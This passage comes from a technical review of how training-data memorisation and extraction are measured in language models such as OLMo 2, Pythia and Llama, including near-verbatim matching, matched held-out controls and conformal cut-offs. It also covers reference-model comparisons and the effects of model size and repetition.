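| Fifth | 0.041 | 3 | 22 |

The versions differ only in punctuation. The model fails the greedy test because of a single token, although it has in effect recited the sentence. The probability of generating a version within one edit of the exact text is at least 0.468, the sum over the versions the search found. Within five edits, it is at least 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text. A user who wants a 90% chance of success needs 15 attempts to get the exact text, but two are enough if up to five edits are acceptable.

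The choice of distance also matters. Four of the ten most probable versions are two or three edits from the original but differ from it at 22 of the 32 positions. Hamming distance with a tolerance of five would exclude all four. Their combined probability is 0.148, slightly higher than that of the exact text.

### Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2

To see how often this matters, Cooper and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 10,000 Wikipedia articles from the training data of OLMo 2. The results for the 32B model were:

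| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search, probability at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

(The greedy rate of 0.74% quoted earlier for the same model comes from a different sample of Wikipedia passages.)

Both beam search rates are underestimates, and the true rate for exact matches is the 1.61% found by exact scoring. Allowing five edits with greedy decoding raises the rate from 0.61% to 1.62%, and accepting lower probabilities while still requiring an exact match raises it to 1.61%. Making both changes raises it to at least 2.57%, more than four times the rate in the standard test, so a test that makes only one of them still misses a large share of what the model can reproduce.

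Nearly half of the passages that counted as extractable from the 32B model counted only because the tolerance allowed near-verbatim matches. For many of them, the exact text had zero probability under top-k sampling. For half of the passages extractable from the 7B model, the exact text accounted for less than 0.03% of the near-verbatim probability.

The proportional increase was much smaller on the Enron emails, where the rate for Pythia 12B rose from 6.52% for exact matches to 7.80% within five edits. In the median extractable email, the exact text made up 62% of the near-verbatim probability for Pythia 12B, compared with under 5% for Pythia 1B. The training data contains many duplicates of these emails, which may help to explain the larger model's high share.

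### *The Great Gatsby* on Llama 2

For the novel, Cooper and colleagues started a new 100-token passage every 20 characters, which gave 13,390 overlapping passages. They ran the version of the search that uses the target, again with a tolerance of five edits.

| Model | Extractable passages | Extractable only near-verbatim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 240 | 76 | 32% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4,324 | 1,606 | 37% |

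With a tenfold increase in model size, the number of passages that the exact test misses grew 21-fold, mostly because the larger model can reproduce much more of the book. The total number of extractable passages grew 18-fold, so the share that the test misses rose only from about a third to a little over a third. The passages overlap so heavily that one unusual dash can affect several of them, so 1,606 is not a count of separate places in the book.

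However, these passages had an average near-verbatim probability of at least 0.086 on the 70B model, 86 times the cut-off, and the highest was 0.863. For 1,289 of them, p_z was exactly zero. The tolerance also affects passages that the exact test finds. Across the whole book, 12.7% of passages gained at least 0.1 in probability when near-matches counted.

As Llama 2 models grew, the exact text made up a smaller share of the near-verbatim probability for the typical extractable passage, the opposite of the trend in Pythia. This was apparently because the larger model could reproduce many new passages, most of them loosely. Among the passages that became extractable only at 70B, the exact text had a median share of 12.9%. The variants differed mainly in spelling, punctuation and minor syntax. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen several editions of the novel, or may have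 learned that such details vary. If several editions are the reason, a low p_z partly reflects which edition the tester used.

### Held-out controls

Accepting more outputs also makes it easier for a model to succeed by guessing, so researchers need to run the same test on text the model has not seen. For OLMo 2, Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 Wikipedia pages created after its training cutoff. Five of these pages (0.1%) counted as extractable from the 32B model within five edits, compared with 2.57% of the training passages.

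All five contained older text. One described elections to a provincial board in the Philippines in wording that appears on about 80 similar pages. Another introduced a list of films submitted for the 2026 Academy Awards with a paragraph that Wikipedia had reused since at least 2012. The others were a report of a motor race, a page on a Norwegian constituency, and an article about Batman that included a newspaper quotation. Cooper and colleagues therefore regard them as cases of memorisation rather than false positives.

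That is fair if it means the model memorised the wording, but it cannot have memorised those particular pages, which did not exist when its training data was collected. The model must also know the wording of some training passages from elsewhere, such as a standard paragraph that may appear in dozens of other articles. In their July 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues therefore treat a near-verbatim success as evidence that the training data contained something within the tolerance of the tested text, and they use matched controls to set the cut-off.

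The other controls produced no matches. For Pythia, the researchers used 2,000 emails from a collection built to test spam filters, excluding messages that contained news articles. For Llama 2, they used 10,457 passages from the first three chapters of *The People's Dictator*, a book published in 2025. None of the three Llama 2 models reproduced any of these passages to within five edits with a detectable probability (0.001 or more). The book comparison is weaker evidence than the Wikipedia one, because a recent book is not a close match for a famous 1925 novel that people have reprinted and quoted for a century.

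## When reproducing a text is evidence of memorisation

Under random sampling, every text has some chance of appearing, so with enough attempts a model may produce a passage that was not in its training data. A definition of extraction that combines a large attempt budget n with a small success threshold p could therefore count chance matches as memorisation. Short, predictable text causes the same problem even with a single attempt. A model will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" almost every time, whichever documents it was trained on.

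Hayes and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure. Answering it requires an estimate of how probable a passage would be if the model had never seen it. Researchers usually get this estimate by running the same test on other text the model has not seen.

### A first control: unseen emails

Hayes and colleagues compared 10,000 of the Enron emails in Pythia's training data with 10,000 emails from TREC 2007 Spam, a spam-filter test collection that Pythia had not seen. With p = 0.9 and a budget of 500,000 attempts, a passage counts as extractable if its single-attempt probability, p_z, is at least about 0.0000046. By this standard, 4.4% of the Enron passages were extractable from Pythia 2.8B, against 0.3% of the TREC passages. The researchers concluded that the Enron matches were almost surely due to memorisation.

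That is fair for the Enron emails as a group, but less so for any one of them. If the Enron emails were as predictable as the unseen ones, about 30 of the 440 successes, or one in fifteen, would have happened without memorisation. Hayes and colleagues describe the unseen rate at p = 0.1 as effectively zero up to 50,000 attempts, but it must be at least 0.3% at 50,000, because those values imply an even lower cut-off, about 0.0000021.

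The two sets of emails also came from different sources. Enron's staff reused the company's signatures, disclaimers and forwarding headers. If this makes their emails more predictable than those in the spam collection, the control understates the number of false positives, but it overstates the number if advertising templates make the spam more predictable.

### The fixed cut-off of 0.001

In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token suffix as extracted only if p_z was at least 0.001, for every book and model. They supported this threshold with two sets of controls. In both, they varied the prefix length from 25 to 800 tokens to check whether a long enough prefix could make ordinary prose pass the test.

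The first set of tests used Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. When the researchers tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, suffixes reached the cut-off in only four small areas. These included quotations from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which were probably in Phi 4's training data from other sources. Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on the book, reproduced much more of it, and more still with longer prefixes. Even then, some long stretches never reached the cut-off.

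For the second set, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training. In one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only suffixes from the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a p_z of 10⁻¹⁵ or higher. The cut-off was therefore at least a trillion times higher than the highest p_z in the rest of the novel.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict cut-off almost certainly misses memorised text. They prefer to undercount, and say they would need many more controls to justify a lower cut-off.

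A single cut-off also suits only one kind of text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper and colleagues looked for cut-offs that only 0.1% of unseen Wikipedia passages would pass. For 50-token suffixes, the cut-off was 0.0000089, less than a hundredth of the fixed cut-off of 0.001. For 10-token suffixes, it was 0.95, so the fixed cut-off would let through a lot of predictable text.

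### Letting unseen text set the cut-off

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replaces the fixed number with a matched comparison. The tester first chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, α, which is the share of unseen passages that the test may wrongly flag as memorised. The test then has four steps:

1. Collect N matched controls, which resemble the tested passages in source, format and length but are known to be absent from the training data.
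2. Score the controls and the tested passages in exactly the same way, for instance by computing p_z with the same model, prefix length and decoding scheme.
3. Multiply α by N + 1 and round down to get a whole number, K. The cut-off is the Kth-highest control score.
4. Flag a tested passage as memorised only if its score is above the cut-off. A tie does not count.

The same rule can be written as a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual a passage's score would be among unseen passages. (It has nothing to do with the success threshold p.) The formula is

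conformal p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1),

and the test flags the passage if this is at most α.

Suppose a tester has 19 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 10%. Then K is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the cut-off is the second-highest control score. If the three highest control scores are 3 × 10⁻⁵, 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁸, the cut-off is 8 × 10⁻⁷.

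| p_z of the tested passage | Controls at least as high | Conformal p-value | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Yes |
| 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No |
| 0 | 19 | 20/20 = 1 | No |

If the tested passage is unseen and was chosen in the same way as the 19 controls, the 20 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The passage is therefore equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The test flags it only if it ranks first or second, so the false-positive rate is 2/20, or 10%. This holds for any distribution of scores, except that ties can make false positives rarer.

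The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 19 controls, the p-value is never below 0.05, so a tester who wanted a 1% false-positive rate could not flag anything. With 5,000 controls, the tester could set the rate as low as 1/5001, or about 0.02%.

Comparing training passages with unseen ones also deals with prompts that give the answer away. The GPT-2 attack could avoid this problem only by using short prompts. Cooper and colleagues told an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 unseen ones. It exactly repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones, so the test finds no evidence of memorisation.

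An earlier method counts a text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. With Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. This isn't a perfect replication, because they had to change the method's success condition to get reliable results, and the prompt for Brunson's remark contains several of the remark's words. Still, it shows that finding a shorter prompt for the Gretzky line is little evidence of memorisation without a control.

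### What the guarantee covers

The test limits the chance of flagging an unseen passage that resembles the controls, but only on average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true rate is above the target for 44% of possible sets, though it is at most 0.18% for 95% of them.

The false-positive rate also applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1% should expect about five false positives. The simplest way to limit the chance of even one is to divide the acceptable chance by the number of passages and use the result as the rate for each passage. Keeping that chance at 0.1% for 5,000 passages would require about five million controls.

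The probability that a flagged passage is a mistake depends on how many of the tested passages the model has memorised, as well as on the false-positive rate. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 passages with a test whose false-positive rate is 0.1%, and the model has memorised only ten of them. Even if the test finds all ten, it will also flag about ten others, so about half of the flagged passages will be mistakes. If the model has memorised 1,000 of the passages and the test finds them all, about nine of the 1,009 flagged passages will be mistakes.

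Some passages are also more prone to false positives than others. If 1% of the controls come from pages built on a template, and all the false positives occur there, an overall false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 10% for template pages. A claim that the model memorised such a page would need controls built on the same template.

As with other extraction tests, a passage that fails may still be memorised.

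### Results on Wikipedia

For their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from 2021 to 2023, which were in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 controls from pages dated 2024. With 10-token suffixes, the greedy test on the 32B model was positive for 7.54% of training passages, against a false-positive level of 1.84%. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

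The researchers calculated each false-positive level by adding one to the number of controls the model reproduced and dividing by 5,001. The 0.04% level therefore comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. The 1.84% level comes from 91 controls, and it doesn't show which of the 10-token successes reflect predictability.

Greedy decoding gives each passage a score of 0 or 1, so the tester cannot choose a stricter cut-off. With p_z, the researchers could set the false-positive rate at about 0.1% for both suffix lengths. They then subtracted that rate from the share of training passages above the cut-off and called the difference the calibrated memorisation rate.

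| Suffix length | Cut-off for p_z | Calibrated memorisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

In the greedy test, the model reproduces short suffixes far more often than long ones, but long suffixes provide more evidence of memorisation because unseen text almost never scores well over 50 tokens. With a suffix of one token, the greedy rate is 65% for training passages, but it is also 58% for controls.

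These cut-offs largely resolve the objection to large attempt budgets. A 50-token suffix with a p_z of 0.00001 would take about 300,000 attempts to produce with 95% confidence, yet for Wikipedia text that probability is good evidence of memorisation. Producing a 10-token suffix is not good evidence, even if the model does it nine times out of ten. The number of attempts is of little use in judging memorisation unless the tester also knows how likely the model is to produce unseen text of the same length and kind.

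The results are sensitive to a few bad controls, however. The researchers found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the training cutoff, and most of the 12 were among the highest-scoring controls. At the strictest false-positive rate, where the top control alone sets the threshold, removing those 12 raised the calibrated memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Leaving them in makes the estimate conservative, because high-scoring controls that are really training text make the test harder to pass.

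### Results on books

The test for Wikipedia passages does not apply to a single book, because a book is not a random sample from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author and scored overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout both. They used the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the cut-off for the earlier one.

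They first had to remove quotations from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and one well-known line could have pushed the cut-off close to 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Cut-off for p_z | Share of book above cut-off | Share above 100,000 times the cut-off |
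|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | One suffix only | – |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ is high for 50 tokens of new prose. It requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.38 per token, and no passage that Dan Brown himself wrote in *The Secret of Secrets* reached it. The fixed cut-off of 0.001 requires a geometric mean of about 0.87.

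This procedure does not give a false-positive rate. The cut-off is the highest score in one control book, and another book by the same author might have given a different one. The last column of the table suggests that this matters less than one might expect. Even if the cut-off for *The Da Vinci Code* were 100,000 times too low, more than half of the book would still score above the corrected cut-off. The method also does not find memorisation in every book it tests. *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but its scores look like those of its control.

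### A definition in two parts

A suffix with a p_z of 10⁻²¹ may be memorised, but nobody will obtain it by sampling. Cooper and colleagues' definition of extractable memorisation therefore requires both a score above the cut-off set by matched controls and near-certain generation within a realistic budget. For Llama 3.1 70B and a budget of 100,000 attempts, suffixes that meet both conditions cover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, compared with 68.5% for the first condition alone. By this account, more than half of the novel consists of passages that the model has memorised but would probably not reproduce in 100,000 samples each.

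Suffixes that the model can reproduce within the same budget, with at most five token edits, cover 18.7% of the book. Above the memorisation cut-off, the figure for these near-verbatim matches is 51.5%, which is lower than the figure for exact matches. True probabilities could not produce this result, because every exact match is also a near-verbatim match. The near-verbatim scores come from beam search, which gives only a lower bound and misses much of the least probable text.

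The second condition also allows methods other than sampling, provided they use about the same amount of compute. Beam search, using about as much compute as 20 samples, recovered exact text that 100,000 samples would not be expected to produce, covering 1.8% of the book. Estimates based on sampling alone therefore somewhat understate how much of the book someone could extract in practice.

Under this definition, a larger budget can't make predictable text count as memorised, because the first condition doesn't depend on n. But the definition relies heavily on the controls, and critics of extraction have questioned whether unseen text is as easy to define as this approach requires.

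### Completing a text after its removal

The most direct way to test whether a model must have seen a passage to reproduce it is to remove the passage from the training data and train again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where greedy decoding reproduced the next 25. They then deleted those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

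The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. This is weaker evidence against using extraction to show memorisation than it appears, because the filter removed only exact copies. If a licence appeared in a thousand documents with a different year or company name in each, most versions would have stayed in the training data. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared even a shorter run of tokens with a target, only about 1% of the sequences could still be completed.

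Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining completions to near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and simple patterns such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorised sequences were licences and other boilerplate, which often exist in many slightly different versions.

The 1% figure supports using extraction as evidence. The original model could complete all of these sequences, and about 99% of the completions disappeared once the overlapping text was removed. For most of them, the model depended on having seen the wording somewhere, but not on one particular copy. This matters if the dispute is over whether a developer used a specific document.

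Liu and colleagues also showed that someone can exploit this gap deliberately. They fine-tuned models to complete six texts word for word, using training sets that contained no long run of tokens from the target text, only material such as short overlapping fragments. A developer could in principle use such a dataset to teach a model a text while truthfully saying that the text was not in the training data.

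Cooper and colleagues reply that neither this study nor the one by Morris and colleagues, discussed below, removed near-duplicates from the text it treated as unseen. They define a passage as unseen only if nothing in the training data is within a chosen edit distance of it. Their reply is a good answer to the 40% figure but a weaker one to the 1%, because the stricter filters removed any near-duplicate that shared a long enough run of tokens. It doesn't cover the deliberately built datasets, because a text cut into short fragments may have no near-duplicate in the training data. Most people would still say that the model had learned such a text from its training data, so the problem there lies more in the definition of unseen text than in the use of extraction as evidence.

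### Predictable text and reference models

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, and that a model can answer an arithmetic question correctly without having seen it in training. If the training data contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" followed by its 31-digit answer, a model that reproduces the answer may have memorised it or worked it out.

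They propose to measure memorisation by comparing two models. One is the model under test, and the other is a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. In practice, the memorisation of a text x is

log₂(probability of x under the tested model / probability of x under the reference model),

or zero if the reference model gives x the higher probability. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻²⁰, the tested model has memorised 40 bits of it. Both models should do well on a sum, so the measure for a sum should be close to zero.

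This approach compares two models on the same text, so it measures the predictability of the passage itself and testers don't have to find similar passages, as they do for the matched comparison. However, the result depends on the reference model. For experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more data, including everything the tested model had seen. If the reference model has also memorised a passage, the comparison will subtract genuine memorisation along with predictability.

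Cooper and colleagues' reply about near-duplicates does not address the example with the sum, which would hold even if the training data contained no duplicates. They could answer it better with their own method. If the controls are other sums that the model has not seen, the model should solve those too, and the cut-off will rise. The two papers agree on the central point that producing a text is not enough to show memorisation.

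### Prior-aware memorisation

A third kind of comparison changes the prefix but keeps the model and the suffix. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) argue in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* that a suffix can be probable just because it is common. After "The murder was committed by", a model may write "John Doe" because that is the usual placeholder name, not because it remembers a particular document.

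In one approach, a suffix counts as memorised only if it passes two tests. First, its probability after its own prefix, p_z, must be above a minimum, which is 0.01 for four-token names and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes. Second, p_z must be much higher than the suffix's average probability after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. For example, if p_z is 0.02 and the average is 0.001, the ratio is only 20 and the suffix looks generic. If the average is instead 10⁻¹², the ratio is 20 billion, which indicates a strong link between the prefix and the suffix.

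With the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first test failed the second. Four-token names failed most often, and many of them belonged to well-known people and places. In a set of 50-token suffixes from a public extraction contest, about 40% also failed, even though each full sequence of prefix and suffix occurred only once in the training data.

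This correction is useful for short names and agrees with the Wikipedia results for 10-token suffixes. For longer text, a model may have memorised a suffix that fails the second test. A model that has memorised a licence may be relatively likely to produce it after many different prefixes, which lowers the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues note that exposure to a text can raise both of the probabilities they compare. Their measure tests whether a suffix is tied to one prefix, which is a narrower question than whether the model has stored its wording.

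The cut-off for the ratio is also a weak point. The researchers set it for each model by averaging the ratios of some suffixes they considered easy to predict. A few very large ratios can dominate such an average, and the researchers acknowledge that the cut-off does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

To validate the measure, the researchers compared it with *counterfactual memorisation*, the difference in a text's score between models trained with and without that text. Across 50 passages and small GPT-2 models, the correlation was 0.71, so the new measure, which takes less compute, tracks counterfactual memorisation but cannot replace it for individual passages. The comparison somewhat favoured the new measure, because when the researchers retrained a model without a passage, they deleted only that combination of prefix and suffix and left the suffix wherever else it occurred.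 Both measures therefore ignore what the model learned from those other occurrences.

### The difficulty of finding true controls

Of these approaches, only the matched comparison has a stated false-positive rate, but the reliability of that rate depends on the controls. A text with a recent date can contain older wording, as pages from 2024 did in the Wikipedia experiment. Finding that wording took an exhaustive search with AI agents and manual checks.

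That search creates a risk of circular reasoning. When text is predictable, it is often because people have written it before. If researchers look for an earlier source whenever a control scores highly, and reclassify the control as training text when they find one, few false positives will remain. The problem is worst for short suffixes. Cooper and colleagues did not remove contaminated controls when they varied the suffix length, because at one or two tokens they would have had to remove nearly every control. Reclassification is more convincing for 50-token suffixes, since a long exact match with an older page is unlikely to be a coincidence.

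Recent controls can also be too new. A model's training data may cover the subject of a 2022 article in other sources, which helps the model predict the article's wording. The same data may contain nothing about an event in 2024. Some of the gap between training passages and controls may therefore come from learned facts rather than memorised text. Controls that are too new make the cut-off too low and produce too many claims of memorisation, whereas old text among the controls makes the cut-off too high. The effect of learned facts should be smaller for 50-token exact matches than for short ones, because facts rarely determine 50 tokens of wording. Cooper and colleagues accept that some mismatch can remain however carefully a tester chooses the controls.

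For some texts no close match can exist. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of most models, and there can be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as a control. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other unseen mysteries or general English prose instead, and stating clearly that the comparison is looser. When no single control fits, they also recommend testing several books and using the strictest cut-off. For *The Hunger Games*, this raises the cut-off from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which is still far below the 0.001 of the earlier study.

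## Comparing models by extraction rate

A graph of the extraction rate against the attempt budget n shows how a model's single-attempt probability p_z varies across the tested passages. For a given success threshold p, each value of n corresponds to a probability cut-off τ, and the extraction rate at that n is the share of passages whose p_z is at least τ. The curve climbs steeply where many passages have a p_z close to the cut-off and is flat where few do.

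The curves of two models can cross. Suppose a tester scores 1,000 passages on two models, with these invented results, and every other passage has a p_z of zero:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with a p_z of 0.8 | 20 | 10 |
| Passages with a p_z of 0.01 | 5 | 40 |
| Extraction rate for n = 1, p = 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Extraction rate for n = 100, p = 0.5 | 2.5% | 5.0% |

Model A's extraction rate is twice model B's with one attempt, but half of model B's with 100. The curves cross at 69 attempts, when a passage with a p_z of 0.01 first has an even chance of appearing. But if one model's curve is above the other's at every n, that model has the higher rate for any combination of n and p, because n and p affect the rate only through τ.

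The greedy rate counts the passages in which every target token is the model's top-ranked next token, however probable that token is. It is therefore not a point on this curve, and a model can have a higher greedy rate than another model even if its curve is lower.

### Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B

Hayes and colleagues found such a pair of models. Their main experiment used 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, the public text collection that both the Pythia models and GPT-Neo 1.3B were trained on. The prefix was the first 50 tokens of each passage and the target suffix the next 50. The researchers calculated p_z for top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1, converted it to extraction rates for a range of n and p, and ran the greedy test for comparison.

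Pythia 1B had the higher extraction rate under greedy decoding, at 0.76%, but GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher rate under sampling at every n for the same p. A developer who ran only the greedy test would choose GPT-Neo as the safer model, although people can extract more from it than from Pythia by sampling.

Which ranking applies depends on how someone queries the models. Someone who sets the temperature to zero and tries once will get more of these emails from Pythia 1B. Greedy decoding reproduces every passage with a p_z above 0.5, so if GPT-Neo's lead extends to that cut-off, the extra passages that Pythia yields under greedy decoding must have a p_z of 0.5 or less. At low cut-offs, GPT-Neo's lead must come from passages that greedy decoding misses because at least one target token ranks second or lower.

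The example involves one pair of models and one collection of emails, and a rate of 0.76% corresponds to only 76 passages. It shows that the two measures can disagree, but not that they often do.

### Model size

The table gives each model's greedy extraction rate and its ceiling, the highest rate that top-k sampling can reach with any number of attempts. The larger Pythia models had higher rates on both measures.

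| Model | Greedy rate | Ceiling with k = 40 | Ceiling divided by greedy rate | Attempts to match the greedy rate at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | 5.27% | 6.9 | 150 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 7.0 | about 57 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 5.2 | 40 |

(The ceiling for Pythia 1B comes from the reproduction that Cooper and colleagues published in March 2026. The figure of 57 follows from the 169 attempts that Hayes and colleagues report for p = 0.999.)

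The ceiling is the share of passages whose target tokens all rank in the top 40. A single token outside the top 40 makes p_z zero, so no number of attempts will produce the passage. Like the greedy rate, the ceiling depends only on the tokens' ranks, not on how probable they are. It is an upper limit on the extraction rate, since some of the passages it counts may have a p_z so small that nobody could generate them in practice. The ceiling also rises with k, so two models' ceilings are comparable only if the tester used the same k for both.

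Hayes and colleagues conclude that the greedy test underestimates extraction more for larger models, which is true in percentage points but not in proportion. The gap between the greedy rate and the ceiling is 7.74 points for Pythia 2.8B and 13 points for Pythia 12B, so the test misses 774 passages on the smaller model and 1,300 on the larger. But the ceiling is about seven times the greedy rate for the smaller model and only about five times for the larger.

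They also report that extraction rates roughly double when the number of parameters doubles, for most choices of n and p. The two measures in the table grow more slowly. Between 1B and 12B parameters, each doubling multiplies the greedy rate by about 1.5 and the ceiling by about 1.4.

The trend has exceptions. On code from GitHub, Pythia 6.9B had lower extraction rates than Pythia 2.8B at the settings the researchers plotted, though Pythia 12B had the highest. For every Pythia model, the rates were highest on GitHub, lower on the Enron emails and lowest on Wikipedia. A claim that one model memorises 3% of its training data and another 1% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the passages came from.

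### When the greedy rate overstates the risk

The greedy rate can overestimate or underestimate risk, depending on the probability of success, p, that an attacker requires. An attacker needs more than 169 attempts to match the greedy rate of Pythia 2.8B if p is 0.999, but only three if p is 0.1.

With nine attempts and p = 0.999, a passage needs a p_z of at least 0.54, so the sampling rate cannot exceed the greedy rate. A company that allows only sampling and enforces a similar limit on attempts could fairly say that its greedy rate overstates how much a user is almost certain to extract, though not how much a user might extract once.

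### Repeated text

Models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data. Hayes and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B with phone numbers that recur in the Pile, using each number as the target suffix and the text before it as the prefix. The greedy rate, the sampling rate and the gap between them all grew with the number of repetitions.

Phone numbers that occur often may differ from rare ones in other ways. A company's switchboard number, for instance, may always follow the same wording, which would make it easier to predict. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing how often each text appears in the training data. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) did so with passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The study scored the output with Rouge-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much of two texts consists of the same words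 in the same order, even if other words come between them. Scores rose with the number of exposures and with model size. After 128 exposures, a model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most of the test passages.

Models of similar size can respond very differently to the same amount of repetition. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small existing models (trained them further) on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text before each address or number and checked whether that address or number appeared anywhere in the output. They compared ordinary training with two methods that limit memorisation. Gradient clipping caps how much a single example can change the model in each training step, and differentially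 private training also adds random noise.

| Model | Ordinary training | Gradient clipping | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The table gives the lowest tested number of repetitions at which the model revealed at least half of the addresses and numbers. Repetitions are counted as copies in the data, which the models went through three times, so ten copies meant 30 exposures. Noor and colleagues used a different set of 80 to 200 addresses and numbers at each level, so part of the variation between levels may be chance.

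Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but that guarantee does not cover data added later. VaultGemma is also a weaker language model than Gemma 3 1B, which may be why it learned the new details less well.

An extraction rate therefore depends on both the model and how often the sampled text occurs in the training data. The first three models in the table might all look safe when tested on text that occurs once, but testing them on text that occurs ten times would show differences between them.

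### Individual passages

Even when the average rises with model size, a smaller model can be more likely to reproduce some passages. Tiwari and Suh looked for such passages by calculating p_z for every passage on each of five OPT models, which range from 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

| Result | Names (4 tokens) | Ordinary suffixes (50 tokens) | Suffixes from an extraction contest (50 tokens) |
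|---|---|---|---|
| p_z rose with every increase in size | 35.5% | 62.0% | 67.9% |
| p_z was highest in a mid-sized model, though higher in the largest than in the smallest | 40.2% | 30.4% | 27.4% |
| p_z was lower in the largest model than in the smallest | up to 10.1% | up to 1.1% | up to 0.2% |

The remaining passages had a dip in p_z at an intermediate size. A passage can have both a peak and a dip, so the paper's percentages add up to more than 100.

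If size made no difference, one of the three mid-sized models would have the highest p_z about 60% of the time. The observed figure for ordinary suffixes is 30%, which is consistent with a strong effect of size. The percentages also include differences too small to matter in practice. In one of the paper's examples, the highest probability any model gave to a fragment of program code was about 10⁻⁸.

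Other reversals are large. The smallest OPT model produced "Heiko Maas" with a probability of 0.46 when prompted with a sentence about a German diplomatic source followed by the words "Foreign Minister". The probability was lower for all the larger models. Many articles link that name to that office, so the output may not come from memorising one document. Even so, a developer who tests only the largest model in a family cannot assume that the smaller ones are safer for every name.

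Tiwari and Suh also compared greedy decoding with five sampling schemes, on OPT with passages from the Pile and on Llama with passages from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The sampling schemes overtook greedy decoding after 3 to about 20 attempts in all but one case, which took 81. With 30 attempts, sampling extracted up to 2.14 times as many passages as greedy decoding. For X attempts, they counted a passage as extracted if its p_z was above 1/X, which corresponds to a success threshold of about 0.63. With a lower threshold, sampling would have overtaken greedy decoding sooner.

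The paper's results for partial matches show how much a comparison can depend on the decoding scheme. Under top-k sampling, about one name in ten was more likely to appear with exactly one wrong token than with none. Under random sampling, the share was at least 36% for names from Common Crawl and 52% for names from the Pile, because random sampling allows thousands of improbable variants whose probabilities add up. The paper concludes that partial leakage is usually no easier than exact leakage, but this depends on not counting exact matches as partial. If "partial" meant at most one wrong token, a partial match could never be less likely than an exact one.

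### Diffusion language models

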